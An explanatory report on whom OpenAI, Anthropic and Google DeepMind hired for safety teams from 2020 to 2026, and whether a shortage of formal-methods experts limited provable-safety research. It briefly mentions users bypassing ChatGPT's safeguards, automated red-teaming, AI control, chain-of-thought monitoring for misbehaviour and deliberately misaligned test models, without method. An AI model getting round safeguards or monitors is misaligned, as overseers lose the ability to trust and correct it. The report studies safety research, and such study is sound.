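# Who frontier AI labs hired for their safety teams, 2020 to 2026, and whether a shortage of formal-methods experts limited their research

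## Safety teams, hiring profiles and the three scarce skills

Frontier AI labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ research groups to keep those models from causing harm. Between 2020 and 2026 these groups hired mostly machine-learning engineers and experimental researchers, who study a model by training it, probing it and measuring what it does. Practitioners of an older tradition in computer science and engineering instead write down exactly what a system must never do, then prove mathematically that it never does it. Provable safety aims to extend that tradition to advanced AI. The labs advertised for few people with the training it requires and left such research largely unstaffed. One proposed reason, the scarcity explanation, is that too few people had the skills.

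### What counts as a safety team

A safety team is a group inside a lab whose stated job is to make the lab's models safe or aligned. An aligned model does what the people responsible for it intend. Staff who guard the lab's computers, write its policy positions or make its models more capable belong to other groups. Safety teams' jobs still differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* describes a team responsible for the safety and fairness of the company's latest Gemini models, which is close to product work. Google DeepMind also has a team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human breadth of ability. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026)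 gives that team's aim as reducing existential risks from AI.

Labs redrew the boundaries of their safety teams, OpenAI most of all. Its Superalignment team absorbed an earlier alignment team in 2023 and lasted until May 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. By June 2026, OpenAI was hiring for a team called Alignment, according to its listing *Researcher, Alignment*. Its Safety Systems division was building a separate group to study misalignment risks well before they could do harm, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut a third group, Preparedness, at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied. These changes make headcounts unreliable, since a researcher can leave a "safety team" without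 changing project.

Team names can also mislead. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team ran from September 2024 to early 2026. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It hardly counts as a safety team under the definition above, although The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor.

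At Anthropic the lines were steadier. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* lists Alignment and Interpretability among its research teams in 2023, and mentions a new team then starting up to test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic still has teams for all of this work, each with a one-line mission. The main safety teams of the period were these:

| Lab | Team | Years | Stated job |
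|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years |
| OpenAI | Alignment | Until July 2023; again by June 2026 | Keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values as they grow more capable |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems | 2024 or earlier, to 2026 | Ensure that the company can release its most capable models responsibly |
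| OpenAI | Preparedness | From 2023; end disputed | Assess whether models pose catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them |
| Anthropic | Alignment (also Alignment Science) | 2023 or earlier, to 2026 | Understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | 2023 or earlier, to 2026 | Understand how large language models work internally |
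| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | From about 2023 | Analyse what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | From 2016, earlier under other names | Reduce existential risks from AI systems |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety | Gemini era, from 2023 | Answer for the safety and fairness of the latest Gemini models |

### Job titles

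A hiring profile is the set of skills, experience and degrees that an employer asks for and uses to choose candidates. Job titles don't reliably indicate it. The guide *Research scientist vs. research engineer* describes a traditional division of labour in which research scientists come up with original ideas and research engineers set up and run the experiments that test them. Scientist posts, unlike engineer posts, typically require a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences. On some teams, according to the guide, there is no difference between the two roles.

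Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, reviewed public job descriptions at large AI employers and found the scientist and engineer roles converging. Scientists write code that must run at scale, engineers contribute ideas and co-author papers, and the remaining differences are mostly in rank, pay or how much theory someone has studied. This is a position paper that quotes adverts without counting them, so it is better evidence of how employers describe the roles than of how often people move between them.

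Some labs stopped distinguishing researchers from engineers in their job titles. According to its 2025 careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, Anthropic gave research and engineering hires the same title, "member of technical staff". Farquhar and Shah think of their openings the same way, with some people more like engineers and others more like scientists. The old titles are still in use, though. Google DeepMind posted *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) the same month.

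The split between engineers and researchers has also persisted under the shared title. Anthropic told applicants that the candidates it interviewed were "strongly bimodal" in both engineering and research experience, meaning that most had either a lot or very little of each. It said it had tailored its interviews accordingly. "Member of technical staff" can therefore cover someone who writes machine-checked proofs and someone who debugs training runs. Finding out a team's mix of skills requires looking at its members' backgrounds as well as their titles.

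### Formal methods, theorem proving and control theory

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does it. The statement is called the specification, and the proving is called formal verification. For example, an engineer might write down the rule that the traffic lights at a junction never show green in two crossing directions at once, then run a program that checks every state the light controller can reach. Testing would cover only some of those states, while verification covers all of them, provided the engineer has described the controller correctly.

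Theorem proving with a proof assistant is the branch of formal methods for systems with too many states to enumerate, or infinitely many. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, that checks every step of a proof. Suppose a proof engineer, someone whose job is to write and maintain such proofs, has to show that a sorting routine is correct. The specification has two clauses. For every list L, the output sort(L) must be in ascending order, and must contain exactly the elements of L, each as many times as before. Without the second clause, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass. The engineer proves both clauses, typically by induction on the length of the list, and the proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before.

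Control theory is the mathematics of steering a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time, and proving that it stays within bounds. A thermostat will do as an example. Say that every minute it cuts the room's deviation from the target temperature to 80 per cent of what it was, while draughts and sunshine push the temperature by at most 0.2 degrees either way. Write e(t) for the deviation after t minutes. Then

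|e(t+1)| ≤ 0.8 × |e(t)| + 0.2.

If the 0.8 and the 0.2 are right, a room that starts within one degree of the target can never leave that band, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1. No finite number of thermometer readings could prove this.

Control theory is unrelated to "AI control". Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists AI control among the team's experimental research topics and describes it as methods to keep advanced AI systems safe in unfamiliar or adversarial scenarios.

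### The guaranteed safe AI framework

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) grouped several existing proposals for provable safety under one name and gave them a common framework. They criticise current practice because testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot rule it out. They cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of release despite months of detailed evaluation. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof that the system always meets its specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to. They use "safety" more broadly than is usual in formal methods, to cover the most important specifications of correct behaviour generally. The guarantee rests on three components.

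The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is. Without one, a verifier can check only the system's outputs, and harm usually comes from the effects of those outputs. Engineers already build such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and control theory is the natural skill for that work. The authors doubt that hand-built models will be accurate enough for settings that involve people or whole economies. They expect machine learning to supply the model, perhaps through language models that write probabilistic programs (programs that encode chances as well as rules), or through methods that infer a whole distribution of theories from data. That is work for statisticians and machine-learning researchers, who may have none of the three skills. Formal methods are needed for the most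 ambitious models, where someone has to prove that a simplified model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.

The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Writing one draws on formal methods, which supply the languages for it, and on control theory, because people who design automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications. In a probabilistic temporal logic, for instance, one can state that the chance of a vehicle ever colliding stays below a given figure. "The drone stays inside this region" translates easily into mathematics, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is harder to translate because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and reasonable people disagree about the edge cases of "harm". Skill in logic helps with writing the specification, but it is less clear how much it helps with deciding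 what the specification should contain.

The verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. It draws on formal verification, including theorem proving, and on control theory, which can prove that a system stays inside a safe region. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof concise enough for people to understand and check. Ad hoc tests and automated red-teaming, in which a tool searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, fall between Levels 1 and 5. The paper aims for Level 8 or above. Checking a finished proof is comparatively easy, and the paper estimates that a trustworthy checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. Finding the proof is harder, and even proofs of relatively simple properties of ordinary software require highly specialised labour.

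Even with a strong proof, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. The paper gives a simple bound. If a system is proved to meet its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, the bound is about 37 per cent. A better model would raise that figure, but more proof engineers would not. A shortage of people trained in formal methods is therefore only one of the shortages that could hold the agenda back.

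### What the evidence can and cannot show

None of the three labs seems to have published a breakdown of its safety staff by training. The closest available figures are from Anthropic, whose 2025 careers page and *Shape how AI meets the world* both report that about half of its technical staff have a PhD and about half had earlier machine-learning experience. These round figures cover technical staff across the whole company, and the safety teams could differ widely from the average. They also don't separate PhDs by field, so a doctorate in mathematical logic is counted together with one in fluid mechanics. They do show that a lack of machine-learning experience did not in itself rule out a technical job at Anthropic, which is relevant to specialists in proofs.

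The other evidence is indirect. Job adverts show what an employer publicly asked for at a certain date, but not why it left a skill out. A lab that never mentions formal methods may not want people with that skill, or it may want them but not ask because it expects none to apply. Broad adverts are also hard to interpret, because they can cover skills they don't name. Farquhar and Shah tell applicants that there is no one "type" they are looking for, so a proof engineer could in principle be hired without any advert having mentioned formal methods. Adverts are more informative when the employer gives a reason for the request. OpenAI, recruiting for Superalignment, called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem", which is a view about the problem rather than a claim that logicians were scarce.

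Interviews with hiring managers give more direct evidence of preferences, including which of two good candidates a manager would choose and why. But each manager describes one team at one time, often to an audience of likely applicants, and people do not always choose the way they say they do.

CVs and author lists show whom the labs hired. A thesis on program verification is solid evidence that a person once had the skill, but not that the lab hired them for it or let them use it. Author lists overrepresent people whose work the lab publishes, and they can include outside collaborators who were never on staff. At Anthropic, at least, they cover more than research scientists, since the company says every paper has engineers among its authors. Neither CVs nor author lists show whom a lab turned down or who never applied.

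That gap matters because the scarcity explanation is a claim about what the labs would have done if more specialists had existed. The strongest evidence for it would be verification jobs that stayed open for months, offers that specialists turned down, or a research lead who said publicly that they had wanted to start a proof-based project but found nobody to run it. It would count against the explanation if a lab employed specialists and then assigned them to other work.

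## What the job adverts asked for

Fifteen adverts and hiring posts for the three labs' safety teams, dated from 2020 to 2026, do not mention formal methods, proof assistants or control theory. Six come from OpenAI, six from Google DeepMind and three from Anthropic. Most ask for experience training and testing machine-learning models, or for enough software engineering skill to support people who do that work.

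The adverts are hard to compare. Labs rarely date them, so many can be dated only by a saved copy, and the wording may be years older than the copy. Labs also list their requirements differently. Google DeepMind separates required or minimum qualifications from preferred ones. Anthropic has one list for people who "may be a good fit" and another of things strong candidates may also have, and tells applicants they need not match everything. OpenAI usually gives a single list describing who might thrive in the job, so it is hard to tell what would have ruled a candidate out.

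### The first calls, 2020 and 2021

Few adverts survive from these two years. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, Christiano (2020) advertised for machine-learning engineers and researchers to join a team of seven at OpenAI, and expected to add one or two people over the following months. About 60 per cent of the team's work was training models to summarise texts too long for the human trainers to read. Another 20 per cent was applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's product, and the remaining 20 per cent was conceptual research and experiments in which people debated each other. New recruits would write training code, monitor training runs, design experiments and maintain the software that assigned work to about 70 human helpers.

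Christiano said the team was limited by a lack of excellent researchers and engineers who were excited to work on alignment. By his account, a shortage of people did hold the work back in 2020, but the team needed them for work it had already chosen. One commenter asked whether the engineering job would suit strong engineers and mathematicians with no background in machine learning. The reply was that a machine learning background was very helpful, but that strong engineers who wanted to learn could also apply, with no promises for that round. It did not mention mathematicians. The round had only one or two places, so hiring a specialist in proofs would have filled at least half of them.

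The other surviving document is closer to an essay than an advert. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) described what the engineers then at Anthropic had in common, starting with experience of distributed systems (software that runs across many machines at once) and numerical systems. It explained that experiments on a real AI system need custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had developed such skills before the previous 18 months, and the lack was affecting Anthropic's recruitment. Both early documents therefore report a shortage that includes engineers. No listing from DeepMind's safety team seems to survive from either year.

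### OpenAI from Superalignment to 2026

OpenAI was recruiting on a larger scale by July 2023, when it launched Superalignment. It invited people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment to make the switch, and said they would be critical to solving the problem. *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (Crouse, 2023) reported vacancies for a research engineer, a research scientist and a research manager. OpenAI made no comparable offer to people from logic, verification or control engineering, who would have had to learn both machine learning and alignment.

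In its advert for a *Research Engineer, Superalignment*, which survives in a copy from July 2024, OpenAI asked for people who had implemented machine-learning algorithms and could build interfaces for displaying or collecting data. They would run experiments, diagnose failed training and manage large datasets. One of the team's research questions was how to train models to be aligned in worst-case situations. Formal methods would suit that question, but the duties OpenAI listed were experimental, such as finding inputs that lead a model to catastrophic outputs.

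OpenAI's requirements were similar after Superalignment closed. In March 2025 it advertised for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* on its alignment team. It asked for a PhD or equivalent research experience in a field such as computer science, data science or cognitive science, and skill in designing and optimising large machine-learning systems.

Among OpenAI's 2026 adverts, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, in a copy from June, comes closest to the language of proof. OpenAI wanted "mathematical rigor" and named maths contests as one possible sign of a strong record in technical problem solving. Neither is a request for proof skills, since the advert mentions rigour in a sentence about turning vague research questions into measurable experiments and lists the contests beside competitive programming and systems work. It also lists hands-on experience with large models, fluency in Python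 and PyTorch (the field's standard programming tools), and a background in reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, or in a neighbouring area. The team also studies how to get models to "verify what they did", which means getting them to check their own work and admit their mistakes and is unrelated to formal verification.

Two more OpenAI adverts from 2026 were specific about other skills. For the misalignment group in its Safety Systems division, OpenAI asked for at least four years in AI red-teaming, security research, adversarial machine learning or a related safety field, and a record of finding and exploiting weaknesses in systems. It called a degree nice to have but not required. The other advert, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, in a copy from August 2026, concerns whether people can rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before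 answering, to spot misbehaviour. OpenAI wanted strong empirical machine-learning expertise but did not insist on direct experience with chains of thought, and it preferred people who were not committed to a single method of studying models. Both adverts leave room for people with unusual backgrounds who can already experiment on large models or attack them.

### Anthropic's Alignment Science advert

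Anthropic's main alignment advert hardly changed in almost two years. An April 2024 copy of the advert, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, opens by addressing someone who wants to build and run "elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". Its first list includes significant experience in software, machine-learning or research engineering, some experience with empirical AI research projects, and some familiarity with technical AI safety research. The rest of that list concerns temperament, such as a preference for fast collaborative projects over long solo efforts. The second list covers papers in machine learning, language processing or AI safety, experience with large language models and reinforcement learning, and practice with complex shared codebases.

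In January 2026 Anthropic still had the same opening, the same two lists and the same sample projects in its San Francisco advert. Five other things had changed:

- The title had become "Research Engineer / Scientist".
- A list of seven current topics had replaced a list of seven papers. The new topics included automated alignment research and model welfare, which asks whether models have interests that matter morally.
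- The pay range had narrowed from $280,000–$600,000 to $315,000–$340,000.
- Anthropic now required at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, although the advert still told applicants that they did not need formal credentials.
- A sentence in the company description, that Anthropic had no boundaries between engineering and research, had gone.

The London version, also from January 2026, used the same lists. Anthropic was hiring there for only two of the topics, AI control and alignment stress-testing (building deliberately misaligned models to study how alignment fails), and warned applicants that it was prioritising growth in San Francisco.

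The topics changed but the qualifications did not, so Anthropic evidently thought the same kind of person could do all of this work. A proof engineer would have matched the first item, because maintaining machine-checked proofs is a form of software engineering, and could have picked up the third by reading. The obstacle was the second item, experience of empirical AI research. Few people gain it on a verification project, and the sample projects consist almost entirely of experiments, evaluations and the tools for running them. Anthropic's advice to apply without every skill made this less of a barrier, but a proof engineer would still have been at a disadvantage.

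The company description at the end of the advert suggests a reason for this profile other than a shortage of formal-methods experts. Anthropic says that it sees AI research as an empirical science, with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science, and that it values a few large research efforts over "smaller and more specific puzzles". Anthropic uses this passage in its adverts generally, so it reveals little about the alignment team in particular.

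Anthropic's Interpretability team recruited separately. In a post written to attract engineers, Anthropic predicted that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks to progress in interpretability and ultimately in AI safety. The post's first example of a difficult engineering problem was a distributed shuffle, which puts a dataset spread over many machines into random order.

### Google DeepMind in 2022, 2025 and 2026

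Google DeepMind was more candid in its hiring posts than in its formal listings about whom the safety team would take. Shah and Irving (2022), in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, invited people with backgrounds in machine learning or cognitive science to apply. Research scientists needed a record of research. The teams would accept someone without a PhD who had comparable skill, but did not expect to find such a candidate. The rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Neither cognitive scientists nor software engineers needed a background in machine learning, but software engineers needed experience with high-performance code and large shared codebases.

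The cognitive-science post is relevant to the claim that a shortage of formal-methods experts limited the research. One of the two teams planned to have AI systems debate each other in front of human judges. Because the plan depended on how people weigh arguments, the team advertised for specialists in human cognition and did not require a machine-learning background. If the plan had called for proofs, the team could have advertised for logicians on the same terms.

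By February 2025 the two teams had become one, AGI Safety and Alignment, which was recruiting research scientists and research engineers but no longer had a separate post for cognitive scientists. It planned to favour engineers in its first batch of hiring, and encouraged strong software engineers with some machine-learning background to apply. The team described people as by far its biggest bottleneck, and guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would achieve about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. This public statement from a research lead is close to the sort of evidence the scarcity explanation needs. But it describes a general shortage, and the accompanying plans were for monitoring, evaluations and debate, and included no proof-based project held up for lack of staff.

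In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah wrote mostly about character. They especially wanted people who believed in the team's mission, took initiative and worked well with others. Their one technical condition was that researchers be fairly skilled engineers, though they cared mostly about how productive someone would be with AI coding agents. They planned to hire excellent people first and then adapt the team to them. Taken at face value, this means an excellent proof engineer could have introduced a new line of work.

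In its formal advert that month, Google DeepMind set undemanding minimum requirements: a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and some experience of working with research teams. Someone who had spent three years writing verified software in a university group would have met all of them. The preferred qualifications, which were applied research on the safety of frontier systems and experience of training large models, would have been harder to meet. One listed duty was to develop "AGI control systems", which refers to AI control, not control theory.

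Related teams at DeepMind also looked for engineering experience. *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team Is Hiring for Applied Interpretability* describes an ideal candidate with machine-learning engineering experience. DeepMind's June 2026 advert for a Frontier Safety Mitigations post required at least five years of software development experience and listed experience of detecting and responding to cyberattacks as preferred.

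### A DeepMind post open to theorists

One advert, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Alignment*, fits this pattern badly. Its only firm requirement is a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. The work may be "empirical, conceptual, or theoretical". A PhD in mathematics, physics, machine learning, computer science, statistics or computational neuroscience counts as an advantage. Practical machine-learning experience is not listed as either a requirement or an advantage.

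A specialist in theorem proving could have had all the academic qualifications for this job, since doctorates in the subject usually come from computer science or mathematics departments. A control theorist would also have met the requirement, although the advert does not list an engineering doctorate as an advantage. The advert is therefore evidence against any claim that the labs' stated criteria excluded such specialists.

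DeepMind said here that technical safety research draws on expertise in deep learning, reinforcement learning, statistics and the foundations of agent models (mathematical accounts of systems that pursue goals). It did not ask for proof skills. It described its method as producing designs that reduce risk and validating them empirically. A theorist in such a team might analyse how a learning algorithm behaves without writing a specification or using a proof assistant.

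The advert is also hard to date. It was still on a third-party jobs site in June 2026, but it describes the team's purpose in terms that DeepMind was using in 2022, before the reorganisation, so the text probably dates from around then. Another undated DeepMind advert, *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, describes the team similarly and also mentions conceptual and theoretical projects. That post required experience of writing and running machine-learning experiments and enough mathematics to understand research papers, so only the scientist post was open to a theorist who had never run an experiment.

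### How many adverts named the three skills

The table lists the fifteen texts, with Anthropic's two adverts from January 2026 in one row. "Copy" marks the date of a saved copy, used where the listing is undated.

| Lab and post | Date | Required or main criteria | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3 alignment (Christiano) | 2020 | No list; machine-learning background "very helpful" | None listed |
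| OpenAI, Superalignment call | July 2023 | Success in machine learning | None listed; alignment experience not needed |
| OpenAI, Research Engineer, Superalignment | Copy, July 2024 | Implementing machine-learning algorithms; building data interfaces | No separate list |
| OpenAI, Researcher, Alignment Science | Copy, June 2026 | Hands-on work with large models; Python and PyTorch; reinforcement learning or similar; mathematical rigour | No separate list |
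| OpenAI, Researcher, Misalignment Research | Copy, June 2026 | Four or more years in red-teaming, security, adversarial machine learning or similar; research record | Advanced degree or equivalent |
| OpenAI, Researcher, CoT Monitorability | Copy, August 2026 | Hands-on work with large models; depth in alignment, interpretability or empirical machine learning | Experience with chains of thought |
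| Anthropic, Research Engineer, Alignment Science | Copy, April 2024 | Software, machine-learning or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety research | Papers; language models; reinforcement learning; complex codebases |
| Anthropic, the same role in San Francisco and London | Copies, January 2026 | As in 2024, plus a bachelor's degree or equivalent | As in 2024 |
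| DeepMind, two alignment teams (Shah and Irving) | May 2022 | Varies by job: research record; ability to reproduce a machine-learning paper; high-performance code | For some jobs, experience with language processing or large codebases |
| DeepMind, Senior Research Engineer, Alignment | Undated; copy, April 2024 | Technical bachelor's degree or equivalent; running machine-learning experiments | Research experience; distributed computing; safety research |
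| Google DeepMind, Research Scientist, Alignment | Undated; copy, June 2026 | PhD in a technical field or equivalent | PhD in one of six fields, including mathematics and physics; alignment knowledge |
| Google DeepMind, scientists and engineers | February 2025 | Engineers: software skill with some machine learning. Scientists: PhD or comparable research skill | None listed |
| Google DeepMind, technical staff (Farquhar and Shah) | July 2026 | Researchers: fairly strong engineering | Belief in the mission; initiative; teamwork |
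| Google DeepMind, Research Engineer | July 2026 | Bachelor's degree or equivalent; three years in software or machine learning; work with research teams | Applied safety research; training large models |

None of the fifteen adverts mentions any of the three skills, even as a preference or an example. A keyword count would give a different result, because words such as "control" and "verify" appear with other meanings.

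Finding none of these skills in the adverts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the texts come from only about eleven separate recruiting efforts. The three Anthropic texts are versions of one advert, and several of the others belong to the same recruiting round. If a quarter of all the labs' safety adverts had named one of the skills, the chance that eleven picked at random would all omit them would be (3/4)¹¹, or about 4 per cent, so a rate that high is unlikely. If one in ten had, the chance would be (9/10)¹¹, or about 31 per cent, so finding none would be unsurprising. The texts are also not a random sample, since they are the copies that happened to survive, and the Anthropic ones cover a single team. It is reasonable to conclude that the labs' safety teams did not routinely ask for these skills, but they may sometimes have done so.

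The labs seem to have left formal-methods skills out of their adverts more from lack of interest than because they expected nobody to apply. They named other uncommon specialisms when they had a use for them, such as cognitive science at DeepMind in 2022 and adversarial security research at OpenAI in 2026. They could easily have added "experience with proof assistants is a plus" to an advert.

### Adverts that did involve formal methods

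In 2026 people with training in formal methods could find openings at or around all three labs, outside the alignment teams. Anthropic's security department advertised one in *Security Labs Engineer* (2026), which first appeared by mid-March and was for a small group that runs experimental security projects. In the version on its job board on 6 June, Anthropic wanted at least seven years of experience in software or security engineering and did not mention formal methods. A rewritten version dropped the seven-year minimum and added a project on a formally verified kernel. The exact day of the change is uncertain, because a copy that a jobs site stored on 5 June already has the new introduction. The kernel project appears in the copy of 22 June and in one that a jobs site dated 17 July.

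A kernel in this sense is a small program that carries out one of a model's basic operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a specialised chip. A compiler translates it from the form that engineers write into machine code, in a series of steps called lowerings. Call the original program P₀ and the versions that follow P₁, P₂ and so on, down to the machine code Pₙ. In the project that Anthropic describes, every lowering comes with a machine-checked proof that the program before it and the program after it are equivalent:

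Pᵢ(x) = Pᵢ₊₁(x) for every input x.

Together, the proofs show that P₀(x) = Pₙ(x) for every x, so the machine code computes what the engineers wrote. An attacker who had tampered with the compiler could no longer change the kernel's behaviour unnoticed, because the altered step would lack a valid proof. Stating the property for real chips takes care, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

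Despite this project, Anthropic did not require proof experience. It asked for depth in at least one area that most software engineers never work in, such as firmware or hardware security, applied cryptography, operating system internals, formal methods and verification, reverse engineering, or high-assurance systems. A cryptographer who had never used a proof assistant could therefore qualify. The pay range was $405,000 to $485,000 both before and after the advert was rewritten.

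The job is also only loosely related to alignment. The security team defends against intruders, perhaps working for a foreign state, and the kernel proof would show that nobody had corrupted the compiled code. It would not show whether the model running on that code was honest, because a deceptive model also depends on correct matrix multiplication. The same advert mentions cryptographic proofs that a given output came from a particular model, but that output could still be harmful. Both kinds of proof might form part of a larger safety argument, but neither specifies how a model should behave. Anthropic also warned that only about 30 per cent of the projects might succeed, and they lasted weeks rather than quarters, whereas a provable-safety agenda would need people for years.

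The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI, set much more demanding requirements for its *Program Director, Formal Methods*. In a copy of the advert from August 2026, it asked for deep expertise equivalent to 5 to 10 or more years in the field. The director should also have applied formal methods to consequential real-world systems, led a large research programme and earned the trust of others in the field. The Foundation advertised a salary of $300,000 to $370,000 and wanted projects under way within months.

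The person the Foundation hires will mostly direct money and other people's research, by choosing grants and contracts, starting short technical projects, and bringing academics, companies, governments and AI labs together. The job's purpose is cyber resilience. The Foundation hopes AI systems can help produce verified software fast enough to eliminate whole classes of security flaws, with independent checkers confirming the proofs. The advert comes close to provable safety only where it says the Foundation wants stronger assurance for "the constraints governing AI-enabled systems" as well as for critical software. A grant for that work could fund provable-safety research elsewhere, but it would not add a proof engineer to OpenAI's alignment team.

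Google DeepMind went further than either and made proof experience a minimum qualification. Applicants for its *Research Scientist, Verified Code Generation, DeepMind* post needed four years' experience in an area such as software verification or interactive theorem proving, and a year with a proof assistant. The lab preferred people who had used Lean 4 and had published at leading venues for formal methods and software security. The scientist would build AI systems that write Lean proofs that code is correct, safe and secure, according to a copy of the advert that Google (2026) posted on 19 June. "Safe" here describes the code, and the duties do not include checking whether the AI system that wrote it has acceptable aims. Mathematicians also had openings outside the safety teams in this period, such as OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Mathematical Sciences*, on a team that adapts models to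 particular fields.

DeepMind's verified-code advert and its July advert for the AGI safety team appeared about five weeks apart, and only the first asked for proof skills. It is therefore unlikely that the company left these skills out of its safety adverts because it expected no applicants. The verified-code advert has since closed, and DeepMind has not said whether it filled the post.

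## How hiring managers chose among candidates

Hiring managers often choose among applicants on grounds that the job advert leaves out. The best evidence on those choices comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. To help its graduates find jobs, MATS has twice interviewed employers about whom they want to hire. Neither of its reports mentions formal methods, proof assistants or control theory.

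### The two interview studies

For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours in the winter and spring of 2024. They promised anonymity and published what they called a distilled consensus, so readers cannot trace any opinion to a particular lab. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Ryan Kidd, a co-author who helps run MATS, described the interviewees as the leaders and hiring managers of safety organisations. The report's own list also includes funders, social scientists, strategists and policy experts.

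MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman conducted 23 interviews and wrote the report. Most of his interviewees were team leads, programme leads, founders or hiring managers, and they came from labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

Neither report gives the number of interviewees who worked at frontier labs, so a statement about "labs" could rest on three interviews or fifteen. MATS also has a stake in the answers, because it trains and recommends the kind of researcher that both studies found in demand. In its second report, MATS praises fellowships like its own as a way to hire.

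### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

yams and colleagues sorted safety researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimentalists who get results quickly and use each one to choose the next experiment. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new lines of research from their own account of the problem. The report's examples include Paul Christiano, who wrote OpenAI's 2020 hiring post. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best managing people and projects.

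Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety in early 2026 that Iterators have good judgement about which experiments are worth running ("research taste") and form their own hypotheses, but work within an existing approach. He had been one as a physics doctoral student, testing new ideas within established theories.

The report ranked the types by how much each kind of employer wanted them:

| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
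|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors do not appear in the ranking for labs. Few organisations of any kind showed much interest in them, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" hire, said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people with big ideas had bad ones.

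A member of Anthropic's Interpretability team disputed the ranking in the comments. In spring 2024, that team considered managers its most important hire and also depended heavily on research engineers. One of the report's authors replied that the two views were compatible, because each new manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators.

Another commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation that already has an agenda will mostly want people to advance it, so the ranking shows which staff would have helped the labs' current projects, but not whether a different project, such as provable safety, would have been better.

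A proof specialist does not fit clearly into one of the three types. In a group already working on provable safety, a proof engineer would be an Iterator. On a team with no such work, the same person would first have to persuade colleagues to start it, which is a Connector's job. The report does not discuss such a case, but its types suggest that skill in proofs was not enough to make someone attractive to a lab, and that the person would also have needed a convincing agenda or a colleague inside who already had one.

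yams and colleagues did say something about theorists in general. They saw few openings for people doing theoretical safety research that did not start from current kinds of AI system, and blamed the focus of the job and funding market. They also thought the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, given how many applied to MATS and how few employers wanted them. Most of those applicants were probably not trained in formal methods, so this says little about the supply of proof engineers. It does show that a kind of research could go unstaffed while people were queuing to do it.

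### Why managers wanted experimenters

Lab managers told yams and colleagues that they had a large backlog of experiments to run, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. An experienced Iterator could start on this backlog almost immediately. According to one author, many interviewees across the field said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

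Nearly every role at the labs also required very strong programming, because each lab runs on an enormous body of its own code that many developers would struggle to navigate. Good code also saves work later for colleagues who build on it. An expert in another field who programmed only moderately well would have slowed a team down, however good their ideas.

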